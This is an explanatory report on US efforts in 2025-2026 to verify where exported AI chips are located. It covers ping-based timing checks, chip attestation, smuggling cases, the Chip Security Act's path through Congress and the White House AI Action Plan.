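# Government and industry uptake of AI chip location verification in 2025

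## What chip location verification is and where the idea came from

Chip location verification means checking which country an advanced AI chip is running in after it has left its seller. The check can use signals from the chip or other evidence, such as an inspector's visit, and does not require continuous tracking. Its main proposed use is to enforce US export controls, which forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. American think tanks worked out the idea in detail during 2024. In 2025 it appeared in bills in Congress, the White House's AI Action Plan and software from Nvidia, the main maker of these chips.

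### The chips and the controls

The chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) built for data centres. GPUs perform many calculations at once. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published in 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that data-centre GPUs add fast memory and circuits specialised for AI, which suits them to training and running large language models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips and AMD's MI325X. The controls also cover a few gaming GPUs, but the debate over location verification is about data-centre hardware.

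The US government says it keeps these chips from China for national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, imposed the first sweeping limits on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a further BIS rule issued in January, describes semiconductors as central to China's technological and military ambitions.

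Policy has moved in both directions since then. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for H200-class and weaker chips bound for China would be refused with case-by-case review. The presumption of refusal still applies to stronger chips. In May, BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a reminder that selling to a company headquartered in China requires a licence even when the company's data centre is in another country.

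The newest rule dates from 16 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged the risk of diversion higher than normal, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Diversion is the movement of a legally sold chip to a country or user that is not allowed to have it, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. The rule also formally withdrew a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

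These rules apply most firmly at the moment of export, and the seller's knowledge of where the chips are declines quickly afterwards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through a handful of large distributors, which typically work through resellers. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what a reseller does next unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. However, they cannot ignore warning signs, which BIS treats as creating a duty to ask questions. The foreign reseller is also liable, but tracing the chips through its records may be impractical unless its government cooperates.

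A smuggler can exploit that gap cheaply. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Fist, Burga and Chilukuri, CNAS, 2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips stayed in a nearby data centre long enough to satisfy inspectors, then went to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, but officials can take years to expose one and add it to the list of buyers that American exporters must avoid.

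### Timing a reply

Most of the debate concerns one technique, ping-based verification, which infers how far away a chip can be from the time it takes to answer a message. ("Ping" is the engineers' word for a short message sent to measure a response time.) A check runs as follows:

1. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, generates a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
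2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key. The signature is a short code that nobody without the key can produce.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the clock.
4. The server confirms that the signature belongs to the chip in question and converts the elapsed time into a greatest possible distance.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare an answer in advance, and no other computer can give the answer because it requires the chip's key. A decoy machine next to the landmark would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the signature, and the measured response time would include that delay.

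The conversion in the last step is simple:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) paper that set out the method for AI chips, puts the speed of a signal in optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. That is two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond and is the physical limit. The round-trip time is divided by two because the message travels out and back, so each millisecond of it allows 100 km of distance by fibre, or 150 km at the physical limit.

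If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km assuming the signal went by fibre, and within 600 km even if its owner had a link running at the speed of light. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A reply after 30 milliseconds allows 3,000 km by fibre, which covers southern China and most of Southeast Asia, so it doesn't show whether the chip is in China. This landmark can rule out mainland China only when the reply arrives within about 20 milliseconds on the fibre assumption, or about 13 at light speed.

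Even the 4-millisecond reply cannot be used to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Malaysia, because Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km from Singapore. This would matter a good deal to an official checking a licence that names a single country, though hardly at all to one who wants to rule out China.

Although a fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between networks and seldom takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, via Stockholm and Munich, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. They also give an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. The formula converts 356 milliseconds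 to a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which excludes no place on Earth. Congestion and any time the chip spends computing its signature also delay the reply, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius.

In the paper's worked example, the landmark is in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo responds in 4.665 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 km of the landmark. A chip resold to a buyer in Shanghai responds in 24.24 milliseconds and could be up to 4,848 km away. (The paper treats these as one-way times, so it does not halve them.) The first result makes it implausible that the chip is in China, and the second calls for an investigation. The 933 km circle does reach North Korea, but the paper dismisses that possibility because the country's internet links are too poor for such a fast response.

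The formula can use the speed of light in a vacuum or the slower speed of signals in fibre. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a bound based on 300 km per millisecond holds whatever equipment an owner buys. But it also gives a wider circle for the same ping time, so more honest owners fail the check. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne expected that chips close enough to pass would often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time. Using the fibre speed fails fewer honest owners but assumes that the owner has no faster route. There is separate evidence on how far a determined owner could exploit such assumptions.

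Several landmarks can narrow the answer, since the chip must lie inside every circle at once. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026) reports a small test on a rented GPU. Using the speed of light as the limit, the test ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations around the world and accepted the true one. One of the 169 probes that responded had the wrong position on record and reported a physically impossible time, which the calculation discarded, so the landmarks' own positions need checking too.

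*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned implementation memo that builds on Brass and Aarne's work of the same title, proposes making the timing more reliable by having each landmark send about 20 pings in a row and keep the shortest time, because network delays can only add to the true travel time. Officials would act only on a suspicious pattern that lasted for hours or days. In the memo's design, the server's ordinary processor passes the messages along, because most AI chips cannot run the exchange over the internet themselves. The design must ensure that this processor can relay the chip's signatures but cannot make them.

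Brass and Aarne distinguish the general problem of locating a chip about which nothing is known from the anti-smuggling problem of confirming that a chip is outside a forbidden country. Chip location verification aims to solve the second problem, which is easier and needs fewer landmarks. Several landmarks each could be enough for Western Europe, Africa, Australia and the Americas, because they are far from China and Russia's main data-centre regions. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need roughly one for each large city or subregion.

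### Proving which chip answered

The signature in the second step depends on attestation, a cryptographic proof that a message came from a particular genuine chip running approved firmware (the low-level software that controls a device). Without attestation, the server could verify only that some machine was nearby.

Nvidia's H100 introduced confidential computing to the company's data-centre GPUs. These hardware features isolate data in use and let a chip attest to its identity and state. Nvidia had commercial reasons to build them before anyone required a location check. A hospital or an AI company that rents a chip in somebody else's building wants assurance that the building's owner cannot read its data, and it has little reason to trust that assurance unless the chip can first prove that it is genuine and unaltered. Location verification measures how long that proof takes to arrive.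 Fist, Burga and Chilukuri thought that the core function might already exist in the attestation interface that Nvidia had opened to early users of the H100.

A location check requires less of the hardware than most other proposals for governing chips. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a device only needs to reliably attest to its own identity, though stronger physical protection for the key it uses to do this would make the result much more trustworthy. The protection in the H100 generation was not built to withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler has.

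Because the method locates a chip only to within a few hundred kilometres, it reveals little about the customer, and the exchange need not carry any information about the customer's work. The same paper describes a version in which the chip measures how long the landmark server takes to reply, does not share the measurement, and reports only that it is in a permitted area. A landmark very close to the chip could give a much more precise position, so privacy depends on where the operator puts the servers.

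### Other ways to find a chip

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is far more precise, to about three metres in good conditions. But the metal in a data centre blocks satellite signals, and Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration in which researchers faked the signals with about $200 of equipment. Authenticated satellite services such as Europe's Galileo OS-NMA may be harder to fake, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), but a data centre would still need an antenna with a view of the sky.

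Checking a machine's location by its internet address costs almost nothing, but so does defeating the check with a virtual private network, which sends traffic through a computer in another country.

Trackers in packaging can follow chips during shipping, when pings don't work because the chips haven't been installed and connected to a network. The trackers stop being useful once the buyer unpacks the chips, and the common radio tags work only within about 100 metres of a reader.

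On-site inspection gives strong evidence and needs no cooperation from the chip, but it takes staff and travel, and inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already on their way to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A non-working replica would fail a timing check because it cannot sign a random number. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use timing as the continuous first check and send inspectors where the readings look wrong or the risk is high.

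### The proposals before 2025

The US government had shown interest in technical solutions before the main papers appeared. When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it asked the public for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested that chips containing them might be exempt from some restrictions. Location verification was one of several ideas that researchers brought to the discussion.

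The broadest early plan, Aarne, Fist and Withers's *Secure, Governable Chips*, came in January 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It argued that export controls were blunt and hard to enforce, and that the chips themselves could do some of the enforcement. It proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had valid, current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence.

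An operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, is a much stronger measure than checking a chip's location, because it gives an outside party power over whether the hardware runs at all. The CNAS researchers maintained that the scheme needed neither secret monitoring nor back doors, meaning hidden ways into a device that bypass its normal security. The two ideas developed in the same literature, which matters because later disputes over location verification have often centred on whether a modest check would lead to stronger controls like this.

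Their requests went mostly to government:

- a White House executive order creating a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to get such mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips;
- promises from the Commerce Department of future access to export markets for firms that built the required features, so that the companies would fund the research themselves;
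- public testing, including prizes for finding flaws, before anyone relied on the mechanisms against serious opponents;
- common standards with allies that hold key places in the supply chain, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

They wrote that commercial chips already had many of the parts, but not with defences strong enough to stop an opponent who physically possessed the chip. They estimated that leading firms would need at least 18 months, and perhaps four years, of technical work to build what was missing. Early versions could go out sooner as firmware updates for chips exported to risky destinations.

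Brass and Aarne followed in April 2024 with a much more modest proposal. They wanted chip companies to take the initiative and try timing checks on the chips most at risk of diversion, without waiting for new hardware. They recommended combining the checks with a central registry of chips, their owners and their registered locations, so that officials could compare each reading with the registered location. They did not expect the checks to stop every smuggler, and compared them to a spam filter, which people find worth having even though skilled senders get past it. They also suggested that industry could benefit commercially, because better detection might reduce the need for bans and licence requirements covering whole countries.

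They estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and this became one of the most repeated figures in the debate. They thought several dozen landmark servers would suffice, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain, though they called these numbers extremely tentative. The total is consistent with those ranges. Forty servers at the top of both would cost $120,000 to install and $260,000 a year to run, or $900,000 over three years.

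Later estimates are higher. In 2025, CSIS estimated that the firmware work alone would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 landmarks would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald give the same annual range. That comes to $25,000 per server per year, around four times Brass and Aarne's highest running cost, for a network several times as large. Both estimates are far below the $500 million or more that CSIS gives for designing one leading-edge AI chip. CSIS also lists costs that neither estimate includes, including audits, incident response and extra compliance staff.

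*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a July 2024 survey of unanswered research questions, still listed how to verify a chip's location as one of them. It noted that nobody could know where an exported chip was or who owned it.

In a CNAS working paper in December, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri named country-level location verification as an example of a mechanism that companies could implement immediately, and recommended further research on higher-stakes mechanisms. They repeated Brass and Aarne's estimate of less than $1 million. They also warned against repeating the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door that let officials read private data, and said they did not advocate a power to shut chips down remotely at will.

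Their main request was that the Commerce Department presume approval for chips with secure location verification when the buyer was in a country such as the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam, and presume refusal for chips without it. Companies could then decide whether to add the feature to gain those sales. In May 2025, members of both chambers of Congress introduced versions of the Chip Security Act, which would instead require chipmakers to include the technology before export, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported.

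## Congress and the case for a legal requirement

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. The House bill's eight original sponsors, four Republicans and four Democrats, also included John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China, and Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee.

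The House bill appeared just after the Trump administration abandoned the Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing without announcing a replacement. Reuters reported that the president was touring the Middle East at the time and announcing deals to send AI chips there. The sponsors were therefore addressing a government that wanted to sell chips to more countries, and much of their argument is about how to do that safely.

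By early December 2026, neither chamber had passed the bill as standalone legislation. Congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill, but had not yet published the final text.

### The bill as introduced

The bill covers export-controlled advanced chips and products that contain them, according to *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. It identifies them by export control classification number, the code that BIS assigns to each type of controlled product, rather than by brand or model. A text that Huizenga offered later in 2025 lists codes 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, and 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products. Using these codes lets the law keep pace when BIS revises its thresholds. For the same reason,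 congress.wiki, a site that summarises bills, warns that the range of covered products could grow over time and raise compliance costs.

The main provision of the House text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered product. The requirement applies before anyone exports the product, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to chips already abroad until someone moved or resold them, and a smuggler who did so would be very unlikely to add location verification.

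The Secretary could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Six months is much too short to redesign a chip, and the CNAS researchers had allowed at least 18 months for the hardened security features they wanted. The first stage would therefore have to rely on software, firmware and whatever the chips could already do. The bill does not name a technique, though ping-based verification was the leading candidate.

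A second provision concerns reporting. Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a covered product would have to tell BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" of any of the following:

- the product is somewhere other than the location given in the licence application;
- it has gone to a different user from the one in the application;
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, which includes attempts to disable or deceive the location check.

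Sellers already have to heed warning signs before a sale, and the proposed requirement would extend their responsibility to what happens afterwards. A timing check could help detect that a chip has moved, but it would be little help in detecting a change of user. If a data centre in Malaysia passed its servers to another company in the same building, the ping results would look the same as before. It is also not entirely clear what an exporter would have to do if a chip stopped replying. The owner might have moved it to China, switched it off or put it behind a new firewall, and silence alone is arguably not credible information about any of these.

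The bill would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips in whatever way it thought appropriate. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user, much like the central registry that Brass and Aarne recommended in 2024, and could make licence holders supply the information. The bill would not require Commerce to do any of this.

The longest part of the bill requires a study of further mechanisms, due within a year of enactment. Commerce would examine ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification" (checks on what kind of computation a chip is doing), and ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work. It would also assess each method's effect on chip performance, its risk of creating new vulnerabilities, and the cost to an opponent of defeating it on a large scale. Under the Senate version, the Secretary of Defense would take part in this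 work. According to Cotton's summary, the timetable for these mechanisms is longer because a new generation of chips takes years to develop.

This second stage could have gone well beyond location verification. Modifying how an illegally acquired chip works could mean slowing it down or switching it off, which would make the mechanism a kill switch, a function that lets an outside party disable a device remotely. The bill called only for a study of such methods, but if the Secretary found any mechanism appropriate, the Secretary had to require it for exports within two years of finishing the study. The bill's only direction on privacy was to "prioritize confidentiality".

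Finally, Commerce would review new mechanisms within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. With each review, it would advise Congress on whether to add to the requirements or replace them, and recommend ways to make export controls more flexible for products with the required mechanisms.

### The sponsors' argument

The sponsors' first argument is that export controls apply at the point of sale, but most smuggling happens through later resales. A check that stays with the chip would give the exporter and BIS evidence from the period when chips are diverted.

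The sponsors pressed this harder after US prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder and others in March 2026 over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. On 20 March the bill's two lead sponsors wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and asked him to start implementing some of its provisions without waiting for Congress. They argued that the concealment methods in past cases showed a need for more modern ways to enforce the controls, but conceded that "no tool is foolproof" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Moolenaar had made the same argument after an earlier indictment, in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*.

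The second argument is commercial. Cotton said in 2025 that the measures would let the country "expand access to U.S. technology without compromising our national security". The bill's opening section expresses the hope that better detection of smuggling will allow more flexible controls and so let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. The 2026 letter promises American companies "greater peace of mind" and new markets.

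An official who cannot distinguish an honest Malaysian buyer from a front company has to delay, limit or refuse sales to both. If location verification shows that the honest buyer's chips are still in Malaysia, the official can approve that buyer's next order quickly and concentrate on other buyers. Location evidence could help to narrow broad restrictions such as BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for five countries.

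It is less certain whether the bill would deliver this. It makes the location check compulsory within months but leaves any relaxation of the controls to recommendations that Commerce and Congress could ignore. The CNAS working paper of December 2024 had linked the two much more tightly, since chips with secure location verification would have earned a presumption of approval in certain countries. Under the Chip Security Act, a chipmaker would bear the cost from the start and could wait indefinitely for the benefit. But under a universal mandate, unlike a scheme limited to certain destinations, smugglers could not avoid the check by buying through a country where it isn't required.

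Both arguments assume that the technology works. Foster, a physicist and chip designer before he entered politics, said in 2025 that he knew the technical tools existed. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's requirements were feasible. Huizenga added a political argument in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, where he described the bill as direct support for the White House's AI Action Plan, which had recommended exploring location verification.

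### Supporters outside Congress

Groups with different concerns supported the bill. FDD Action, which lobbies for what it calls a robust US foreign policy, endorsed it the day before the House committee vote. In *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), the group cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on that scale without technology that lets companies detect it and rules that make them report it.

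FDD Action also cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US AI policy official, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The group presents this gap as a reason to protect the chips. The gap is also a reason to expect more smuggling, because Chinese buyers who can't get a comparable chip at home will pay more for a smuggled one.

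In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the bill a practical way to close a basic gap in knowledge about where the most advanced chips go. She cited a demonstration of timing checks on Nvidia's H100.

The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, emphasised that the sponsors' revisions had made the bill more modest. It noted that the bill requires no specific technology, and that companies rather than the government would have to show that chips are still in authorised places. It also welcomed the option of on-site audits for air-gapped data centres, where chips cannot answer a ping because they have no connection to outside networks. Without audits, some of the customers with the best reasons to isolate their machines, such as allied governments, might have been unable to buy the chips.

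Some of the bill's supporters had a commercial interest in it. In June 2026, half a dozen firms that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology wrote in favour of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that stronger verification would make chipmakers and customers more confident that they were obeying the rules. ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* reported that the firms expected this confidence to bring higher sales, faster approvals, larger transactions and access to more markets.

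Four months earlier, the American Security Fund and the location-technology firm GeoComply had made a similar appeal in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (2026). They urged Congress to pass the bill and move from trusting that chips go where they should to verifying it.

These firms know the technology, and their support is some evidence that vendors think they can meet the requirement. But a mandate would create customers for them whether or not it increased chip sales. The opposition of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, seems to be better evidence of the bill's commercial effect. Its members would make the extra sales that supporters predict, and they evidently did not expect those sales to justify the mandate.

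### How the requirement loosened

Huizenga tried to attach his bill to the House's defence bill in August 2025, using a text very different from the one he had introduced in May. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) is an unfinished discussion draft dated 29 August. One bracketed note reads "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", and another has two question marks in place of a deadline. The draft also makes the report on the study due a year before the study.

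The draft gave Commerce a year, instead of 180 days, to impose the first requirement and the reporting duty. It also defined a "chip security mechanism" much more broadly. In May the term had covered software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms without further detail, and every product had to be "outfitted" with one, which suggests something on or in the machine. The August draft gives four examples:

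- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that all its chips are accounted for, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can establish location "with significant confidence".

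The second option would suit American cloud companies that run their own data centres abroad. They already know where their servers are and might reasonably object to installing new software on all of them to prove it.

Other changes addressed objections about security and competition. The list of methods to study no longer included workload verification or ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. A new clause specified that the measure did not require Commerce to impose a kill switch, a geofence (a mechanism that stops a device working outside a permitted area) or on-chip location hardware. The clause also excluded contract manufacturers that make chips but do not design them, and chips not marketed for AI data centres.

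The clause on kill switches in this draft provides only that the law does not require the Secretary to impose one, so the Secretary could still have chosen to do so. The Secretary could have studied "any other method" thought appropriate and would then have had to mandate whatever improvements the study identified. A Secretary who wanted a kill switch would, however, have faced strong opposition from industry.

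The draft also addressed the possibility that customers would switch to foreign chips that lacked location checks. Commerce would assess every year how competitive those chips were. If necessary, it could extend US controls to them through a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export rules to certain goods made abroad with American technology. If that did not solve the problem, it could waive the requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. Commerce was also to develop incentives, such as faster licensing, for companies that adopted improved mechanisms, which made the promised benefits slightly more concrete than in May.

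The amendment did not become law, and the sponsors' March 2026 letter still described what their bill "would require". The Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, was also dropped from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Many of Huizenga's changes returned in the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the approved version's main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman is a blogger who says she has no legal experience, but the differences are clear from the wording.

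| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Permit location verification | Enable reliable verification of whether a product has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, as far as practicable |
| On-site audits | Not mentioned | Accepted | Accepted |
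| Reporting duty due | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Study of further mechanisms due | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Mechanisms chosen after the study | Compulsory within 2 years | Compulsory within 2 years | Optional, within 2 years |

The most important change is probably in the second row. Under the committee version, verification no longer has to establish where a chip is, only whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". Brass and Aarne had identified this as the easier problem, and a timing check is well suited to it. However, officials would learn less about chips that move between permitted countries, which may be the first stage of a smuggling route.

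The committee's text has a stricter reporting rule than the original. The May 2025 version required exporters to report when they had credible information that something had gone wrong. The new version requires a report to BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. A chip that stops replying would therefore lead to a report, which the earlier text left unclear. The change could also produce many reports about broken servers and network faults, depending largely on how long a "reasonable time" Commerce allows.

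Rehman's main criticism is that the bill calls for "periodic" audit visits. She argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The Super Micro case supports her, since the alleged scheme worked by showing inspectors replica servers in place of the real ones. Prosecutors had announced those charges only a week before the committee vote, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that they had given the bill new urgency. The committee still approved a bill that roughly the same kind of inspection could satisfy.

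It may not be enough, because Commerce would decide which methods to accept. Commerce could require pings for a new reseller in Southeast Asia but accept a certificate from a large American cloud company, or it could accept annual audits from everyone. It could cite the word "reliable" in the committee's text to justify strict requirements, or the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" to justify looser ones. Much of the bill's practical effect would depend on a rule Commerce had not yet written.

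The deadlines also matter, because a generation of AI chips lasts only a year or two. If the committee's version became law in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027. The study would be due a year after that, and any stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Under the original timetable, they would have been compulsory by the end of 2029, and Commerce would have had to adopt any it found appropriate. These are maximum periods, as Rehman acknowledges, and Commerce could move faster.

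### From the committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. The vote shows that the idea faced little partisan opposition, at least once the text had become more flexible.

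The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated in May that carrying out the committee's version would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is about $2 million a year, less than CSIS's lowest estimate of $2.5 million for running a network of landmark servers. The budget office seems to have counted the cost of officials who write rules, conduct studies and read reports, and to have assumed that companies would pay for most of the verification.

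The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 3447. Negotiators were considering the measure as part of the defence bill in November, and in June 2026 the committee vote was still the latest entry in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, which copies the official list of actions on the bill. Cotton's version made even less progress as a separate bill, with no further action recorded a year after he introduced it.

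The defence bill offered a better route, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, but it moved slowly in 2026. The House approved its version, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved S. 4784 in June by 18 votes to 9. But a motion to limit debate on whether to take up the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

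On the same day, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), reports emerged that senators planned to add three export control bills to the defence package: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Neither of these two bills depends on location verification, but the three measures moved together from this point, so the prospects of the location requirement depended partly on arguments about Dutch lithography machines and Nvidia's business in China.

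By September, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include Cotton's bill in the manager's amendment, a large package of agreed changes to the defence bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the defence bill would not move until after the November elections. Senate Democrats, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, used Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to press for votes on the chip measures. Industry groups were urging congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out.

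After the elections, the measures still lacked the support of Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He endorsed them on 3 December, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying this was the first time he had signalled support. That same day, his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

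On 4 December the final text of the defence bill was still unpublished, so the evidence that it contained a location requirement came from press reports of an agreement. It was unclear which version the negotiators had chosen. The Senate package was built around Cotton's bill, which Roll Call described as requiring location tracking mechanisms on the chips themselves. Faisal said the measure in the final negotiations required "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is closer to the House committee's version and suggests that audits were still an alternative.

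Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The House committee's version would require less, since it covers only certain classes of advanced chip and lets Commerce accept methods that don't tag the chip.

Both chambers still had to vote on the final bill, and the president had to sign it. Trump had not publicly backed the chip measures.

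## The administration's choice to explore before requiring

On 23 July 2025, about ten weeks after the House version of the Chip Security Act appeared, the Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the government and industry look into location verification together. It did not call for a mandate. The main chip measures that BIS issued in 2026 relied mostly on licences, customer checks and reports.

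### The wording of the plan

The plan covers location verification in a single sentence, in a part about enforcing export controls. The sentence recommends that the Commerce Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" in advanced AI chips. The stated purpose is to ensure the chips are not in "countries of concern".

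"Explore" is weaker than the language the White House used elsewhere in the same document. It told Commerce to "develop new export controls" on parts for chipmaking equipment. It also wanted to require federally funded research institutions to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen their customers, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The sentence on location verification has no comparable language and no deadline, so officials could arguably satisfy it by holding a few meetings. It also names three lead bodies, only one of which writes export rules, so it would be hard to say who was responsible if nothing happened.

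Some early coverage overstated the passage. Defense One (2025) incorrectly reported that the plan "imposes tracking requirements for advanced chips". Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025) more accurately described the White House as "potentially mandating" location features. A mandate was one possible result of the exploration, but the plan doesn't mention one.

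Checks that use "existing" features, such as the H100's attestation, could cover some chips already in foreign data centres if their owners agreed to run the software. The Chip Security Act would not cover chips already abroad unless someone moved or resold them. "New" features could range from a firmware update to a redesigned chip.

The administration chose only to explore location verification, but its goal is much more ambitious. A timing check cannot "ensure" that no chip is in China, because a smuggled chip may never reply.

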